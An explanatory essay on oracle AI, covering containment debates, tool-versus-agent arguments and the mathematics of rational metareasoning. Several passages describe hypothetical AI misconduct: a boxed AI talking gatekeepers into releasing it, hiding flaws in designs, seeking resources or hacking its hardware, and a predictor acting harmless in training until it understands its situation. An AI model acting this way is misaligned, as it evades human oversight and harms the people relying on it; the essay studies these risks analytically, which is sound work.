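# Meta-level agency in oracle AI: why a question-answering system must choose its computations, and what follows for containment

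## What is an oracle AI, and why was it proposed?

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence meant to affect the world only by answering questions. A person types a question, the system works on it, and an answer appears on a screen. The system should have no other output, such as emails or orders to a factory. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, an encyclopedia entry on LessWrong, an internet forum that has hosted much of the debate.

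The proposal responds to a worry about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) see no strong reason to think that machines cannot exceed human intelligence. A machine far above that level would have great power to achieve its goals, even if they were badly chosen. The general problem of giving AI good goals had proved harder than expected, so they considered a narrower kind of system, one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

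Their definition restricts a system's output but not how it produces that output. A giant table of stored answers would count as an oracle, as would a program that follows the same procedure for every question, or a cunning long-range planner whose only output is text on a screen. Much of the later disagreement about oracles comes from people having different kinds of system in mind.

Sarma and Hay (2017) note that some AI researchers also use "oracle" for any module that other software can query for a specialised task. They distinguish such modules from the superintelligent question-answerer. They also doubt that existing question-answering systems are good models of a superintelligent one, because the existing systems' designs vary too much for rigorous analysis. An oracle AI is also different from the "oracle" of computability theory, an imaginary device that answers in one step questions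 an ordinary program may be unable to settle, and from the "reflective oracles" of game theory, which answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle.

### Oracles, tools and agents

An agent selects actions by their expected contribution to some goal. For example, a program that chooses share trades by the profit it expects is an agent. A tool AI computes and displays results for a person to use, without acting on them itself. Given the same financial information, it would show its user a ranked list of shares. An oracle AI would answer only when somebody asked it a question, such as which of two shares will be worth more in a year.

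Tools and oracles are close relatives, since both leave the last step to a human being. Supporters of tool AI claim that it carries fewer risks than agents do, and the EA Forum, in its entry on the subject, records their proposal that it might solve or even dissolve the alignment problem, the problem of giving AI systems goals that fit ours. "Dissolve" is the more ambitious word: if a system has no goals, nobody has to work out which goals it should have. Familiar software makes the idea attractive. A participant in *Superintelligence 16*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on tools, was pretty sure that no agent would emerge while he ran a modern constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution meeting a list of conditions. (Holden Karnofsky's defence of tools in 2012 set off the best-known exchange on the point.)

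Bostrom divides strong AI into four "castes", which Katja Grace's reading guide to his book *Superintelligence*, *Superintelligence 15* (2014), lists as oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. A genie tries to carry out its owner's wishes, while a sovereign acts in the world on its own goals. *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, another online reference work on AI safety, instead treats oracles as a subtype of genies. On this view, an oracle is already an agent whose assigned task is to answer questions.

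### The hope behind the proposal

The boldest argument for oracles is that dangerous AI systems do harm by acting on bad goals, so an oracle, which takes no actions, needs no safe goals and perhaps no goals at all. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky has an imagined proponent say, "It wouldn't need any goals at all". He rejects this, arguing that a system needs goals to decide how to think.

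In a more cautious version of the argument, an oracle may have goals, but safe ones would be easier to specify than an autonomous AI's. Stuart Armstrong argues for this in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. If libertarians, communists, Kantians, utilitarians and various religious groups each built an autonomous AI that they regarded as safe, he argues, each group would have to put most of its own values into it. But if the same groups set out to build a safe oracle, they would all want a system that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong estimates the difference in difficulty by comparing how long a description each design needs, based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Because human values take a long time to describe, he puts the safe autonomous AI at many orders of magnitude harder than the safe oracle, though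 he adds that readers need not take the calculation too literally.

The argument gives good reason to think that an oracle's builders could leave the contested values out of its specification, but much less reason to think that the rest would be short. Later in the same paper, Armstrong explains that an oracle governed by explicit rules would have to understand its own existence and physical location, how causes work, and what counts as a copy of itself. "Stay in the box" is a short instruction in English because the listener already understands all this. An autonomous AI would presumably need much of the same understanding as well as the contested values, so an oracle may well be easier to specify, though it is unclear by how much.

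### Two ways to affect the world

An oracle can affect the world through its answers, which reach people through its answer channel. Armstrong regards this channel as an oracle's most dangerous tool because it permits social engineering, which means manipulating people to get what one wants. He cites informal experiments in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and other people played gatekeepers, who would earn ten dollars if they refused to release him. He persuaded them to release him in three of five games. Five games between humans are weak evidence of how often a machine would succeed, but they show that a person instructed to refuse can be persuaded to agree over a text connection. An oracle could also do damage without asking for release. It could supply the design for a useful technology with a hidden flaw, or the economy could come to depend on the oracle so heavily that nobody dared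 switch it off.

An oracle can also affect the world through the work it does to produce its answers. It uses processors, memory and electricity. Depending on its design, it may also write and run programs or use other machines. All this happens before a gatekeeper has an answer to inspect. The objection that an oracle remains an agent with respect to its own thinking concerns this second route.

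In practice the two can combine. Suppose an oracle would answer better with twice the memory, and it includes advice in an answer that leads its owners to install more. The advice reaches them through the answer channel, but the oracle gives it because more memory would help it compute its answers.

### Deciding what to look up

Answering a question can require decisions about how to research it and when to stop. For example, a reader asks a librarian how many people lived in Lisbon just before the 1755 earthquake. She could check an encyclopedia, which would take two minutes and probably give a figure. A specialist history would take the afternoon and might explain where the figure comes from. Parish records would take weeks. She tries the encyclopedia, then checks the figure against another book, and the two disagree badly. Now she has to choose between looking for a third source, finding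 out why the first two differ, and reporting a range. Eventually she stops because another hour of reading probably wouldn't change her answer.

The question about Lisbon's population and her answer to it belong to the object level. Her decisions about what to consult, in what order, and when to stop belong to the meta level. These decisions aren't about Lisbon's population, but the quality of her answer depends on them. She also makes them as she works, and would have stopped sooner if the two books had agreed.

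For a computer, the equivalent of opening a book is a computational action, a step of work that the system can choose to do, such as running a check or exploring one branch of a search. A system has meta-level agency if it chooses these steps by how much it expects them to contribute to the answer. This definition doesn't involve the outside world, and the librarian could make all her choices in a locked building. But she might also realise that phoning an archive in Lisbon would settle the matter in ten minutes, and the locked door would then be an obstacle to answering the question.

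The phone call would be an instrumental goal, something sought because it helps with another goal. Some instrumental goals help with a very wide range of ends, as money does for people. For an AI system, the usual examples are computing power and continued operation, since a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. In an extreme example from the LessWrong entry, an oracle might work out that it could answer a question more accurately by turning all matter outside its box into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and so kill everything alive. For this to happen, the oracle must have a goal that more computation would serve, recognise that it would, and have some means of getting the computation, which an oracle with only a text screen seems to lack.

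Containment, also called boxing, means limiting what a system can affect, whether by physical isolation, restricted outputs, time limits or resets. Builders might put the computer inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals, permit it only the replies "yes", "no" and "undetermined", or wipe its memory after each question. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine these methods and many others. Armstrong thinks a well-designed physical box would leave an oracle no way out except through the people who talk to it. Containment is separate from being an oracle, since engineers could box an agent with any goals they liked, or leave an oracle unboxed because they trusted its design. According to Arbital, though, people sometimes treat the study of oracles and the study of boxed oracles as one subject.

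### Oracles with goals and oracles without

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser published a taxonomy, based on an older draft by Daniel Dewey and summarised on LessWrong, that divides oracles by whether they have goals. The first kind, "True Oracular AIs", are agents whose only goal is to give people the information they ask for. Muehlhauser argues that such a system still acts on the world through its answers, and that a highly intelligent one could have large effects even through a narrow channel. He infers that it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human goals, which would require a complete specification of human values. Anyone able to write that specification could build a benevolent AI directly, without needing an oracle.

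This contradicts Armstrong's claim that an oracle can be safe without the contested values. Armstrong and Muehlhauser disagree about whether a goal can be both narrow and safe. Muehlhauser's inference holds only if every oracular goal gives a capable system some reason to manipulate the world, which the taxonomy does not prove.

On the other side stand "Oracular non-AIs", systems that are said to have no goals and to work like very powerful calculators. There are three:

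- An advisor takes in data about the world and computes what its users ought to do. Muehlhauser counts this as no easier than building a benevolent AI, because the word "ought" brings all of human values back in.
- A question-answerer takes in data together with a question and computes the answer. It is hard to keep separate from an advisor, since a user can always ask it what to do.
- A predictor takes in data and produces a probability distribution over future data. It looks the most innocent of the three, but people may act on its forecasts and so change what it was forecasting.

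A bank run illustrates the trouble with predictors. Let *p* be the probability of collapse that the predictor announces, and let *f*(*p*) be the actual probability of collapse once depositors have heard the announcement. An accurate forecast has to satisfy *p* = *f*(*p*), and more than one value may do so. If the predictor announces 1%, depositors stay calm and the bank almost certainly survives, but if it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank almost certainly fails. Both forecasts would be accurate, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one the predictor announces. The equation also leaves open how the predictor arrives at one solution over the other, and it might reach one without comparing them at all. Muehlhauser's conclusion that a powerful predictor would in effect seek to make the world match its predictions therefore does not follow. Still, the example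 shows how a system that nobody gave a goal can have a large effect on events solely through its answer.

The taxonomy explains less about how a system works out its answers. It defines the second group as not seeking goals, and does not even count a system without goals as an AI, but these definitions only settle what to call such a system, not how to build one. In the LessWrong summary, a question-answerer takes its data and its question and then "somehow computes the answer". That "somehow" may hide nothing of interest when the question is easy, but for a hard question it covers everything the librarian did between hearing the question and replying.

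## Why is an oracle said to need goals for its own thinking?

Yudkowsky argues that good replies to hard questions are very rare among all the outputs a computer could produce, and that a system finds them only by steering its own work towards them. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, he says a superintelligent oracle would need goals to plan what knowledge to acquire, distil its sensory data, pick an answer out of all possible responses, and improve its own source code until it became a powerful intelligence.

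### A small target

Only a tiny fraction of possible answers are acceptable. Suppose that answers are 100 characters long and use only 26 letters and a space. There are 27^100 such strings, or about 10^143. Even if 10^24 of them were acceptable answers to some question, a random string would be acceptable with a probability of about 10^-119. When an oracle gives an acceptable answer, something must have improved those odds enormously. Yudkowsky calls this optimization pressure and measures its strength by how small a set of acceptable outcomes it can reach.

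He also explains why people overlook it. If somebody asks you the time and you say "7:30", you don't feel that you are pursuing a goal. But you did want to answer, and you relied on a watch you had bought and on knowing how to turn your head, which you learned as an infant. All this stays in the background, so people imagine that answering questions doesn't require it.

Yudkowsky derives three subgoals from the goal of answering: choosing efficient ways to solve problems, acquiring the necessary information, and improving the system's code. He expects some readers to dislike the word "goal" and replies, "You can quibble about terminology, but the optimization pressure has to be there".

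This proves less than he needs. The watch in his example picks out one minute in 720 whenever somebody looks at it, yet it has no goals. Its makers did the optimizing beforehand. Hitting a small target shows that optimization happened somewhere, but it doesn't show that the system optimizes while it works on a question. The LessWrong summary of the argument fills this gap by defining any method that selects correct beliefs from incorrect ones as an optimization process with the goal of selecting correct beliefs. By that definition, a pocket calculator arguably has a goal too, so having a goal would not be a reason for concern.

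Yudkowsky needs a reason to think that an oracle's designers could not choose all its computations in advance. He offered one four years later, in a debate about Google Maps.

### Google Maps and the Rubik's Cube

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute. Another forum user reposted the part about tools as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012). Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps compares several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The user can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it. He found no single quantity that the software as a whole maximises, and so no reason for it to trick anybody. He expected far more capable systems to work the same way.

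According to Karnofsky, a tool and an agent differ only in the program's last instruction. After calculating which action scores best on a given set of data, a tool displays the calculation, while an agent executes the action. He considered the passage from *Dreams of Friendliness* vague, and complained that it ignored ordinary software, nearly all of which can run as a tool. To people who feared that a tool would gather data on its own, he replied that it would treat its existing data as fixed, or at most have a short approved list of ways to add to them. If more data would help, the tool could print a suggestion.

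All this depends on separating calculation from execution. Karnofsky suspected, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves this separation. It works well for actions in the world, since Google Maps can score a motorway without driving on it, but badly for computational actions, because a system usually has to run a check to learn what it will reveal. By the time the system has calculated the best route, it has already executed many steps of computation, and removing the instruction to drive leaves all those steps in place. Karnofsky's distinction is about the object level and leaves open how the system chooses its computations.

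Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and a major donor to the Institute, had pressed Karnofsky on this a year earlier. In Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), an edited phone conversation followed by emails, Tallinn says the main challenge with an oracle is making sure that calculating the answer is itself safe. Karnofsky responded with a sketch of a program that turns the user's request into a scoring function, predicts the outcome of every possible action, and reports the action with the highest score. He asked which part worried Tallinn. Tallinn chose the prediction function, because a predictor good enough for the job would itself have to be a general AI. The sketch had hidden all the difficulties in that one line, which Tallinn later called "a rug".

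He also proposed a test for anyone with a seemingly safe design. The designer would ask the oracle a very hard question, such as whether P equals NP, an open problem about the limits of efficient computation, and then explain what guarantees that the oracle's work on it has no harmful side effects. Karnofsky thought this a reasonable question for someone who feared that their oracle was unsafe, but he didn't share the fear. His predictor would be a formula modelled on how humans predict, but run on better hardware. He could not see how computing a formula would interfere with the world, and neither man persuaded the other.

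In his 2012 reply to Karnofsky, Yudkowsky objected to a different line of the sketch, the one that goes through every possible action. Google Maps doesn't check every route. If Yudkowsky were designing it, he would start with A* search, a standard method that keeps extending whichever partial route looks most promising. If that were too slow, he would use a faster variant that doesn't guarantee the best route. The route shown would then depend on how the program searched as well as on what the user wanted.

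Yudkowsky's main example was the Rubik's Cube. If a half turn counts as one move, a player has 18 options at each move, so there are 18^20, or about 10^25, sequences of twenty moves. A machine that tried a billion sequences a second would need about 400 million years to try them all. By his account, researchers took fifteen years to prove that some position needs at least twenty moves, and another fifteen to produce a program that solves any position in twenty or fewer. They used new mathematics, new code and a cluster of computers, because the planning ability that people are born with isn't enough. He concluded that an oracle would have to be able to do original computer science and write its own code to improve on humanity's best solutions.

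The example is a good argument that somebody has to do research, but not that the oracle must. Once the researchers had finished, their program could solve one cube after another without discovering anything. An oracle has to do its own research only when nobody has found a method, though people would presumably most want a superintelligent oracle for those questions. Writing code is also different from rewriting oneself. Yudkowsky pointed out that humanity solved the cube without self-modification, and he rated a smarter-than-human oracle that never improves itself as unlikely but not impossible. Of his three subgoals from 2008, improving its own code is the one an oracle could most easily do without.

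Several commenters thought his argument missed the point. One argued that he would have to show that Google Maps was secretly an agent, and that its existence refuted him. Another said that a tool could be powerful enough to be useful while falling far short of superhuman. Automated theorem provers, for example, had already found results that people had not, without doing humanlike research or rewriting themselves. The commenters are right about many tools of this sort. But Karnofsky also expected the same design to carry over to an AI that outperforms people at planning in general, and the commenters' examples don't cover such an AI.

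Steven Byrnes's *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019) accepts Yudkowsky's point that nobody knows how to make and run such an oracle safely. Byrnes separates this point from the economic argument in the essayist Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), that people will build agents because agents do more. He is right to separate them, because the fact that people would pay more for agents is no reason to think that an oracle would turn into one.

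### Thousands of decisions per second

In 2012 both sides mostly pictured programmers writing an AI's procedures by hand. Developers of today's leading systems instead train them, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers until the outputs improve. In *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, Lauro Langosco (2022) applies the argument to a predictor trained this way. He uses "consequentialist" to mean a system that pursues its objective like an expected-utility maximiser and considers every route to it, including manipulating people or hacking the computer it runs on.

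Langosco thinks a predictor may have reason to learn to manipulate people even if training never rewards manipulation, because developers use a fixed set of data and nobody acts on the predictor's outputs until training is over. Long before it is capable of anything alarming, the predictor already makes "thousands of decisions per second" about which inputs to attend to, which computations to prioritise, and whether to continue a train of thought or output a prediction. Training has shaped these decisions to serve accuracy. If the predictor later becomes able to hack its hardware and so gain more resources, he thinks it would naturally generalise by using this ability for accuracy too.

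He labels the post "working notes" and writes that a general predictor doesn't logically have to be a full consequentialist. In a footnote, he calls his conclusion a default assumption and says he doesn't feel sure enough to state it with confidence.

One commenter objected that gradient descent, the usual training method, would hinder the development of a perfect schemer. Gradient descent changes a system in small steps, each in a direction that reduces its errors, so it would have to produce imperfect schemers first. These would sometimes mistake training for the real world and output a less accurate prediction in order to influence events. The next training step would then weaken whatever had produced that prediction. Langosco replied that a system might behave harmlessly while it was too weak to do anything else, and change once it understood its situation. The commenter answered that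 a system that crashes as soon as training ends would also pass every test during training, yet nobody expects gradient descent to produce one.

Training discourages attempts to influence the world, because they reduce accuracy whenever they misfire, but it encourages better choices of computation, because these improve accuracy. The commenter's objection therefore applies to schemes directed at the outside world but not to meta-level agency. A trained predictor could be very good at choosing its computations and have no plans for anything beyond them. Langosco does have a reply to the comparison with the crashing system, since hacking for more resources would serve the same objective as the predictor's existing decisions and crashing would not. Whether habits of choosing computations would generalise that far is an empirical question, and he offers no experiment on it.

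### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers sets the whole argument out in order. It can be reconstructed as five premises and a conclusion:

1. An oracle has limited computation.
2. It cannot answer hard questions without selecting among computations.
3. Good selection weighs how much each computation can be expected to contribute to the answer.
4. A system that selects in this way is an agent over its computations.
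5. Such an agent has reason to seek resources, or remove obstacles, outside the computer.
6. So the oracle reproduces the problem that it was meant to avoid.

Premise 1 is empirical and safe. Every physical computer has finite speed and memory, and people want their answers within some finite time.

Premise 2 combines a mathematical claim with an engineering one. The arithmetic of the Rubik's Cube shows that trying everything is hopeless for some questions, so someone or something has to select which computations to run. If the premise allows the designers to do all the selecting beforehand, it is plainly true, but the rest of the argument doesn't follow. The rest follows only if the oracle itself must select as it works, like the librarian who changed her plans when her two books disagreed. Karnofsky in effect denies that it must when he describes prediction as a formula. Yudkowsky's argument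 is strongest when nobody yet knows a method for answering the question.

Premise 3 is partly true by definition. If "good" selection means getting the best answers for the computation used, then the right quantity to weigh is each computation's expected contribution minus a penalty for the resources it uses, and there is a mathematical theory of how to do this. Whether a real system has to estimate that quantity is an empirical question, since a rule of thumb might pick nearly the same computations without estimating anything.

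Premise 4 is conceptual, and no experiment could refute it. It depends on what we agree to call an agent.

Premise 5 is largely empirical, and the argument depends mostly on it. "Has reason to" can mean that more computing power would improve the answer, which is true of many hard questions. It can also mean that the system would act on that fact, as Tallinn and Langosco fear and as Bostrom fears of powerful search processes. To do so, the system would need some representation of the world outside its computation, and it would have to treat changes to that world as options.

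How much the argument must establish depends on what people hoped for from an oracle. Premise 4 is enough to disappoint anyone who hoped for a system without goals. People who hoped for a system that does no harm outside its box have nothing to fear until premise 5 is established. Even then, an oracle that would use more memory if it could, but has no way of getting any, is much less of a problem than an autonomous AI with the same inclination.

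### Is a selector already an agent?

If running a check counts as an action and a good answer counts as a goal, premise 4 follows from the definition of an agent used so far. But that definition may be too broad, since it could also count many kinds of harmless machinery as agents.

A system needs more than a selection criterion to be an agent in the sense of premise 3. A coin-sorting machine selects by diameter, but it has no expectations about anything. A* search comes closer, because it uses an estimate to decide which partial route to extend next. But it estimates the length of the finished route, not how much the next step of computation will improve the answer, so it probably doesn't qualify either.

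A forum discussion of predictors offers a clearer case. A neural network decides which weather simulations to run and is reinforced according to how much each run changed the forecast's accuracy. It has meta-level agency because it chooses computations by their expected contribution. But it chooses only from a list of simulations, and it could become very good at this without representing the building it runs in, let alone planning to fill it with more computers.

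We also cannot tell from outward behaviour whether something is an agent, because, as Karnofsky notes, one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. We have to look at how the system selects and what it can select from.

Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes the difference by how far a system's forecasts reach. Some reasoning forecasts consequences only within a narrow domain, such as a game of chess. People can follow a chain of events across domains. A chess player, for example, can plan to make a good move to win a game and with it a tournament, rent a car with the prize money, and drive to the supermarket for milk. A system that learned many domains and reasoned across them in this way would start to be a consequentialist about the real world.

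The network that picks weather simulations is on the narrow side of this line. It is harder to say which side a superintelligent oracle would be on. People would ask it about economics, engineering and computer hardware, so it would know a good deal about the world in which its own processors sit. A designer might be able to let the oracle use this knowledge to answer questions but not to decide what to compute next, although that separation might fail if the system learned its own methods of selection.

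Premise 4 is acceptable if "agent" means only a system that ranks its own computations. The argument goes wrong if we then read "agent" in premise 5 as a system that has plans for the outside world.

### Subtasks and subgoals

Yudkowsky's 2008 post invited quibbles about terminology, and one commenter replied that a system might answer questions without having a goal. A toaster toasts because it can't do anything else, not because a goal restrains it from other activities. A much more complicated system might answer questions for the same reason. An outside observer could not tell it apart from a general problem-solver with the goal of answering, because the difference is internal. The commenter argues that a system without a goal has no subgoals either, only subtasks, which do not turn into dangerous ambitions.

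Whether a step is a subtask or a subgoal affects what a system does when the step fails. Suppose somebody asks an oracle to forecast next year's wheat harvest, and part of the work is to solve a large set of equations. If solving them is a subtask, the program calls an equation-solver because it was written to, and when the solver runs out of memory, the program reports an error. If it is a subgoal, the system is solving the equations for the sake of the forecast. When the solver fails, the system may try an approximation, break the equations into smaller groups, or skip them because they would hardly change the result. The two systems can look identical when nothing goes wrong, but engineers could test for the difference by seeing how each responds to a failure.

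The reply succeeds against anyone who infers subgoals merely from the fact that a system answers questions, but it doesn't show that subtasks would be enough for hard questions. A large part of meta-level agency is dropping a computation that has stopped making progress and trying something else, and a system that does this has subgoals in the sense that matters. Nobody can list all the obstacles in an unsolved problem beforehand, so an oracle's users would probably want it to have this flexibility.

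The commenter adds that oracles do nothing by default, like a word processor waiting for someone to type. That is a fair description of an oracle between questions, but it leaves out most of what happens while the oracle is working on an answer, when it may make many choices before it outputs anything.

Still, having a subgoal doesn't commit a system to every means of achieving it. When the wheat oracle runs out of memory, it could settle for an approximation, print a request for more memory, as Karnofsky suggested a system could do for data, or break into another machine. Any of these would help it make the forecast, and designers have some control over which ones it can attempt.

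## How can a system work out which computation to do next?

When its equation-solver failed, the wheat oracle had to choose between several ways to continue. Rational metareasoning is a theory of how to make such choices well. Metareasoning means reasoning about which reasoning to do, and the theory treats it as an ordinary decision. A system should weigh how much it expects each computation to improve its answer against the time and other resources the computation would use. It should do the computation with the greatest net benefit, and stop when none has a positive one.

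The idea comes from the study of the value of information. An oil company considering a geological survey can estimate how much the survey might improve its decision about where to drill, and pay no more than that. According to *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012), J. E. Matheson extended this reasoning to computations in 1968. In the same year, the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control search in chess programs.

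Good later distinguished two standards of rationality. Type I rationality means choosing the action with the highest expected utility, as if thinking took no time or other resources. Type II rationality is "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs", as quoted in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995). Russell and Subramanian remark that a chess program designed to find the right move eventually may take 10^50 times too long to find it.

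### The price of another second

Eric Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* applies this kind of accounting to medicine. He imagines a computer monitoring a patient in intensive care who is struggling to breathe. The computer has to decide whether to start a costly treatment, based on the probability that the patient has a certain condition. The longer it works, the more precise its estimate becomes, but the delay harms the patient. Horvitz multiplies the value of a more precise estimate by a discount factor that falls with time. The product rises and then falls, and the computer should act at the peak, even though more computation would still improve its estimate.

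Urgency also affects which method is best. Horvitz gives the computer two methods. One runs random simulations and becomes very precise in the long run. The other is rougher, but it simplifies the medical model and improves faster at the start. The simulations do better under ordinary time pressure, but the rougher method does better if the patient suddenly shows signs of dangerously low oxygen.

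In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) calculate the best stopping time for a simple case. Suppose that the quality of an answer after *t* seconds of work is 1 − e^(−*kt*), which rises quickly at first and then levels off towards 1, and that each second of delay reduces the answer's value by *c*. The system should stop when the gain in quality from another instant of work would equal the loss from delay, at *t* = −ln(*c*/*k*)/*k*. With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the system should work for 9.16 seconds and can expect a net value of 0.23. If *c* doubles to 0.08, it should stop after 2.23 seconds, and the net value falls to 0.02.

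### The value of a computation

A stopping time is enough for a system that does only one kind of work. The librarian could do several kinds, so she needed a way to compare them.

Let *s* stand for everything a system has computed so far, and let μ_a(*s*) be the score it expects to get if it stops now and gives answer *a*. The best it can do by stopping is then max_a μ_a(*s*). Now suppose that it does one more computation *c*, which leaves it with results *s′*, and then answers. The net value of that computation is

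V₁(*c*, *s*) = E[max_a μ_a(*s′*)] − max_a μ_a(*s*) − cost(*c*)

where E means the average over the results that the computation might have, weighted by their probabilities. In words, it is the expected score of the best answer afterwards, minus the expected score of the best answer now, minus the cost.

The formula rules out a computation when the gain doesn't justify the time, and also when the computation can't make a difference. Liu (1999) lists both cases in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald. The librarian might learn a lot if she spent an hour finding out who compiled the Lisbon parish records, but the hour would add nothing to her answer unless something she learned could change the figure she reports.

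V₁ assumes that the system answers as soon as the computation is finished. But the system could often continue computing, and its next step may depend on what it has just found. The full value of computation accounts for these later steps. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement from doing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence, and credits the definition to Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Calculating it requires a model of all the thinking the system might go on to do.

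### Thinking as a sequence of moves

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which describes a series of choices with uncertain results. It specifies the states a decision-maker can be in, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each step. For a factory robot, the states might be positions on the floor and the actions might be movements.

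Hay and colleagues use the same structure to describe thinking. In their meta-level decision process, a state is the list of results the system has computed so far, which starts empty. In each state the system can either do another computation or stop. A computation adds its result to the list and gives a reward of −*c*, where *c* is the penalty for computing. Stopping ends the process and gives a reward of max_a μ_a(*s*), the expected score of the best answer given the results on the list.

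If V\*(*s*) is the most that the system can expect to earn from state *s* onwards, then

V\*(*s*) = max { max_a μ_a(*s*), max_c ( E[V\*(*s′*)] − cost(*c*) ) }

The system compares answering now with the best computation it could do next, on the assumption that it will keep choosing well afterwards. The full value of computation is the difference between the two:

VOC(*c*, *s*) = E[V\*(*s′*)] − cost(*c*) − max_a μ_a(*s*)

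It differs from V₁ only in replacing the value of answering immediately after the computation with the value of going on optimally.

Hay and colleagues prove that, when every computation costs the same, the value of any policy for choosing computations is the expected score of its final answer minus the expected total cost of its computations. This is the trade-off Good had in mind. But the expected score depends on the system's own probabilities, since the model includes no outside check on the answer. A system with badly wrong probabilities could follow a policy that is optimal by its own estimates and still stop early with a confident wrong answer.

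### Why looking one step ahead fails

Suppose an oracle has to answer a yes/no question. It starts with a probability of 0.6 that the answer is yes, and a correct reply scores 1. It can run a check that gives the right result 60% of the time, whichever answer is true. Each run subtracts 0.01 from the score. The oracle can repeat the check, and the errors are independent.

If the oracle answers at once, it should answer yes, and its expected score is 0.6. Suppose it runs one check first. The check will return yes with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, and the probability that the correct answer is yes then rises to 0.36/0.52, or about 0.69. The check will return no with probability 0.48, and the probability that the correct answer is yes then falls to 0.24/0.48 = 0.5. Answering yes is optimal after either result, so one check never improves the decision, and V₁ is −0.01. An oracle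 that looks one step ahead would skip the check and answer.

That would be a mistake, because the first check can make the second one useful. If the first check returns no, the oracle is at 50:50, and a second check raises its chance of a correct reply from 0.5 to 0.6 at a cost of only 0.01. Suppose the oracle runs the second check only if the first returns no. With probability 0.52 the first check returns yes and the oracle answers yes, which is correct in 0.36 of all cases. With probability 0.48 it runs the second check and follows the result, which makes it right in another 0.48 × 0.6 = 0.288. Its expected accuracy is therefore 0.648. The expected cost is 0.01 + 0.48 × 0.01 = 0.0148, so the plan gains about 0.033 over replying at once.

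Always running both checks gives the same accuracy of 0.648, but carries a computation penalty of 0.02. The oracle reduces this penalty by waiting for the first result before deciding whether to run the second check.

The oracle can do much better still if it can run unlimited checks. The prior odds of 3 to 2 in favour of yes are equivalent to one yes result. The best policy is to keep checking until yes results lead by three or no results lead by five.

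| Plan | Expected accuracy | Expected cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply at once | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| Run one check | 0.600 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| Run two checks regardless | 0.648 | 0.020 | +0.028 |
| Run a second check only after a no | 0.648 | 0.0148 | +0.033 |
| Continue until yes leads by three or no leads by five | 0.835 | 0.124 | +0.111 |

The last plan uses about twelve checks on average. An oracle looking one step ahead would do none of them.

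Hay and colleagues prove that whenever one-step lookahead recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues. They explain that one-step lookahead often stops too early because changing one's mind usually takes more than one computation.

They also prove that, on average, the optimal policy does no more computations than the value of knowing the truth for certain divided by the penalty for one computation. In the example, certainty would raise the expected score from 0.6 to 1, so the limit is 0.4/0.01, or 40 checks. Because the limit applies only to the average, a particular run could last for hundreds of checks if the yes and no results kept cancelling each other out, though such long runs are very unlikely.

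In another of their examples, a system must pick one of three options. Option A is worth either −1.5 or 1.5, and option B is worth either 0.25 or 1.75, with equal probability in each case. Option C has a known worth. The system can find out exactly what A or B is worth, but each investigation reduces its payoff by 0.2. If C is worth 0, the system should investigate A first, for a net gain of 0.05, against about 0.013 if it starts with B. If C is worth 1, it should start with B, for a net gain of 0.2 against about 0.14. The right order depends on the alternatives, even when A and B themselves are unchanged, so a designer can't in general give each computation a fixed priority and have the system do the highest one available.

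Full planning soon takes a lot of computation, so Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It plans any number of computations ahead, but considers only computations about one option at a time. They tested it on simulated problems with 25 options, over 1,000 trials and a wide range of penalties per computation, and it did significantly better than one-step lookahead and the other policies they tried.

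### Searching a game tree

Games were an early test of the theory, because a game-playing program spends most of its time examining possible lines of play. It generates the positions that each move would lead to, then the positions that each reply would lead to, and so on, forming a tree with the current position at its root. The program estimates how good the outermost positions are and carries the estimates back to the root, assuming that each player will choose their best move. Alpha-beta search, a standard method, explores this tree to a fixed depth and skips the branches that it can prove won't affect the choice of move.

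Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treat each step of search as a decision in the same sense as an action in the world. A step is valuable only if it may change the move that the program plays. Suppose that the best move so far has an estimated value of α, and that the program could look further into a rival move. If the rival's new estimate *x* is still below α, the program will play the same move as before and gains nothing. If *x* is above α, it will switch and gain *x* − α. With *p*(*x*) for the probability density of the new estimate, the expected benefit is

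∫ *p*(*x*)(*x* − α) d*x*, taken over all *x* above α

For example, suppose the best move is valued at 0.5 and its rival at 0.4, and a closer look would raise the rival to 0.7 with probability 0.25 and lower it to 0.3 otherwise. The expected benefit of looking is 0.25 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.05, so it is worthwhile if the computation it uses is worth less than that. If no result could raise the rival above 0.5, looking would be worthless, even if the estimate of the rival's value were very uncertain.

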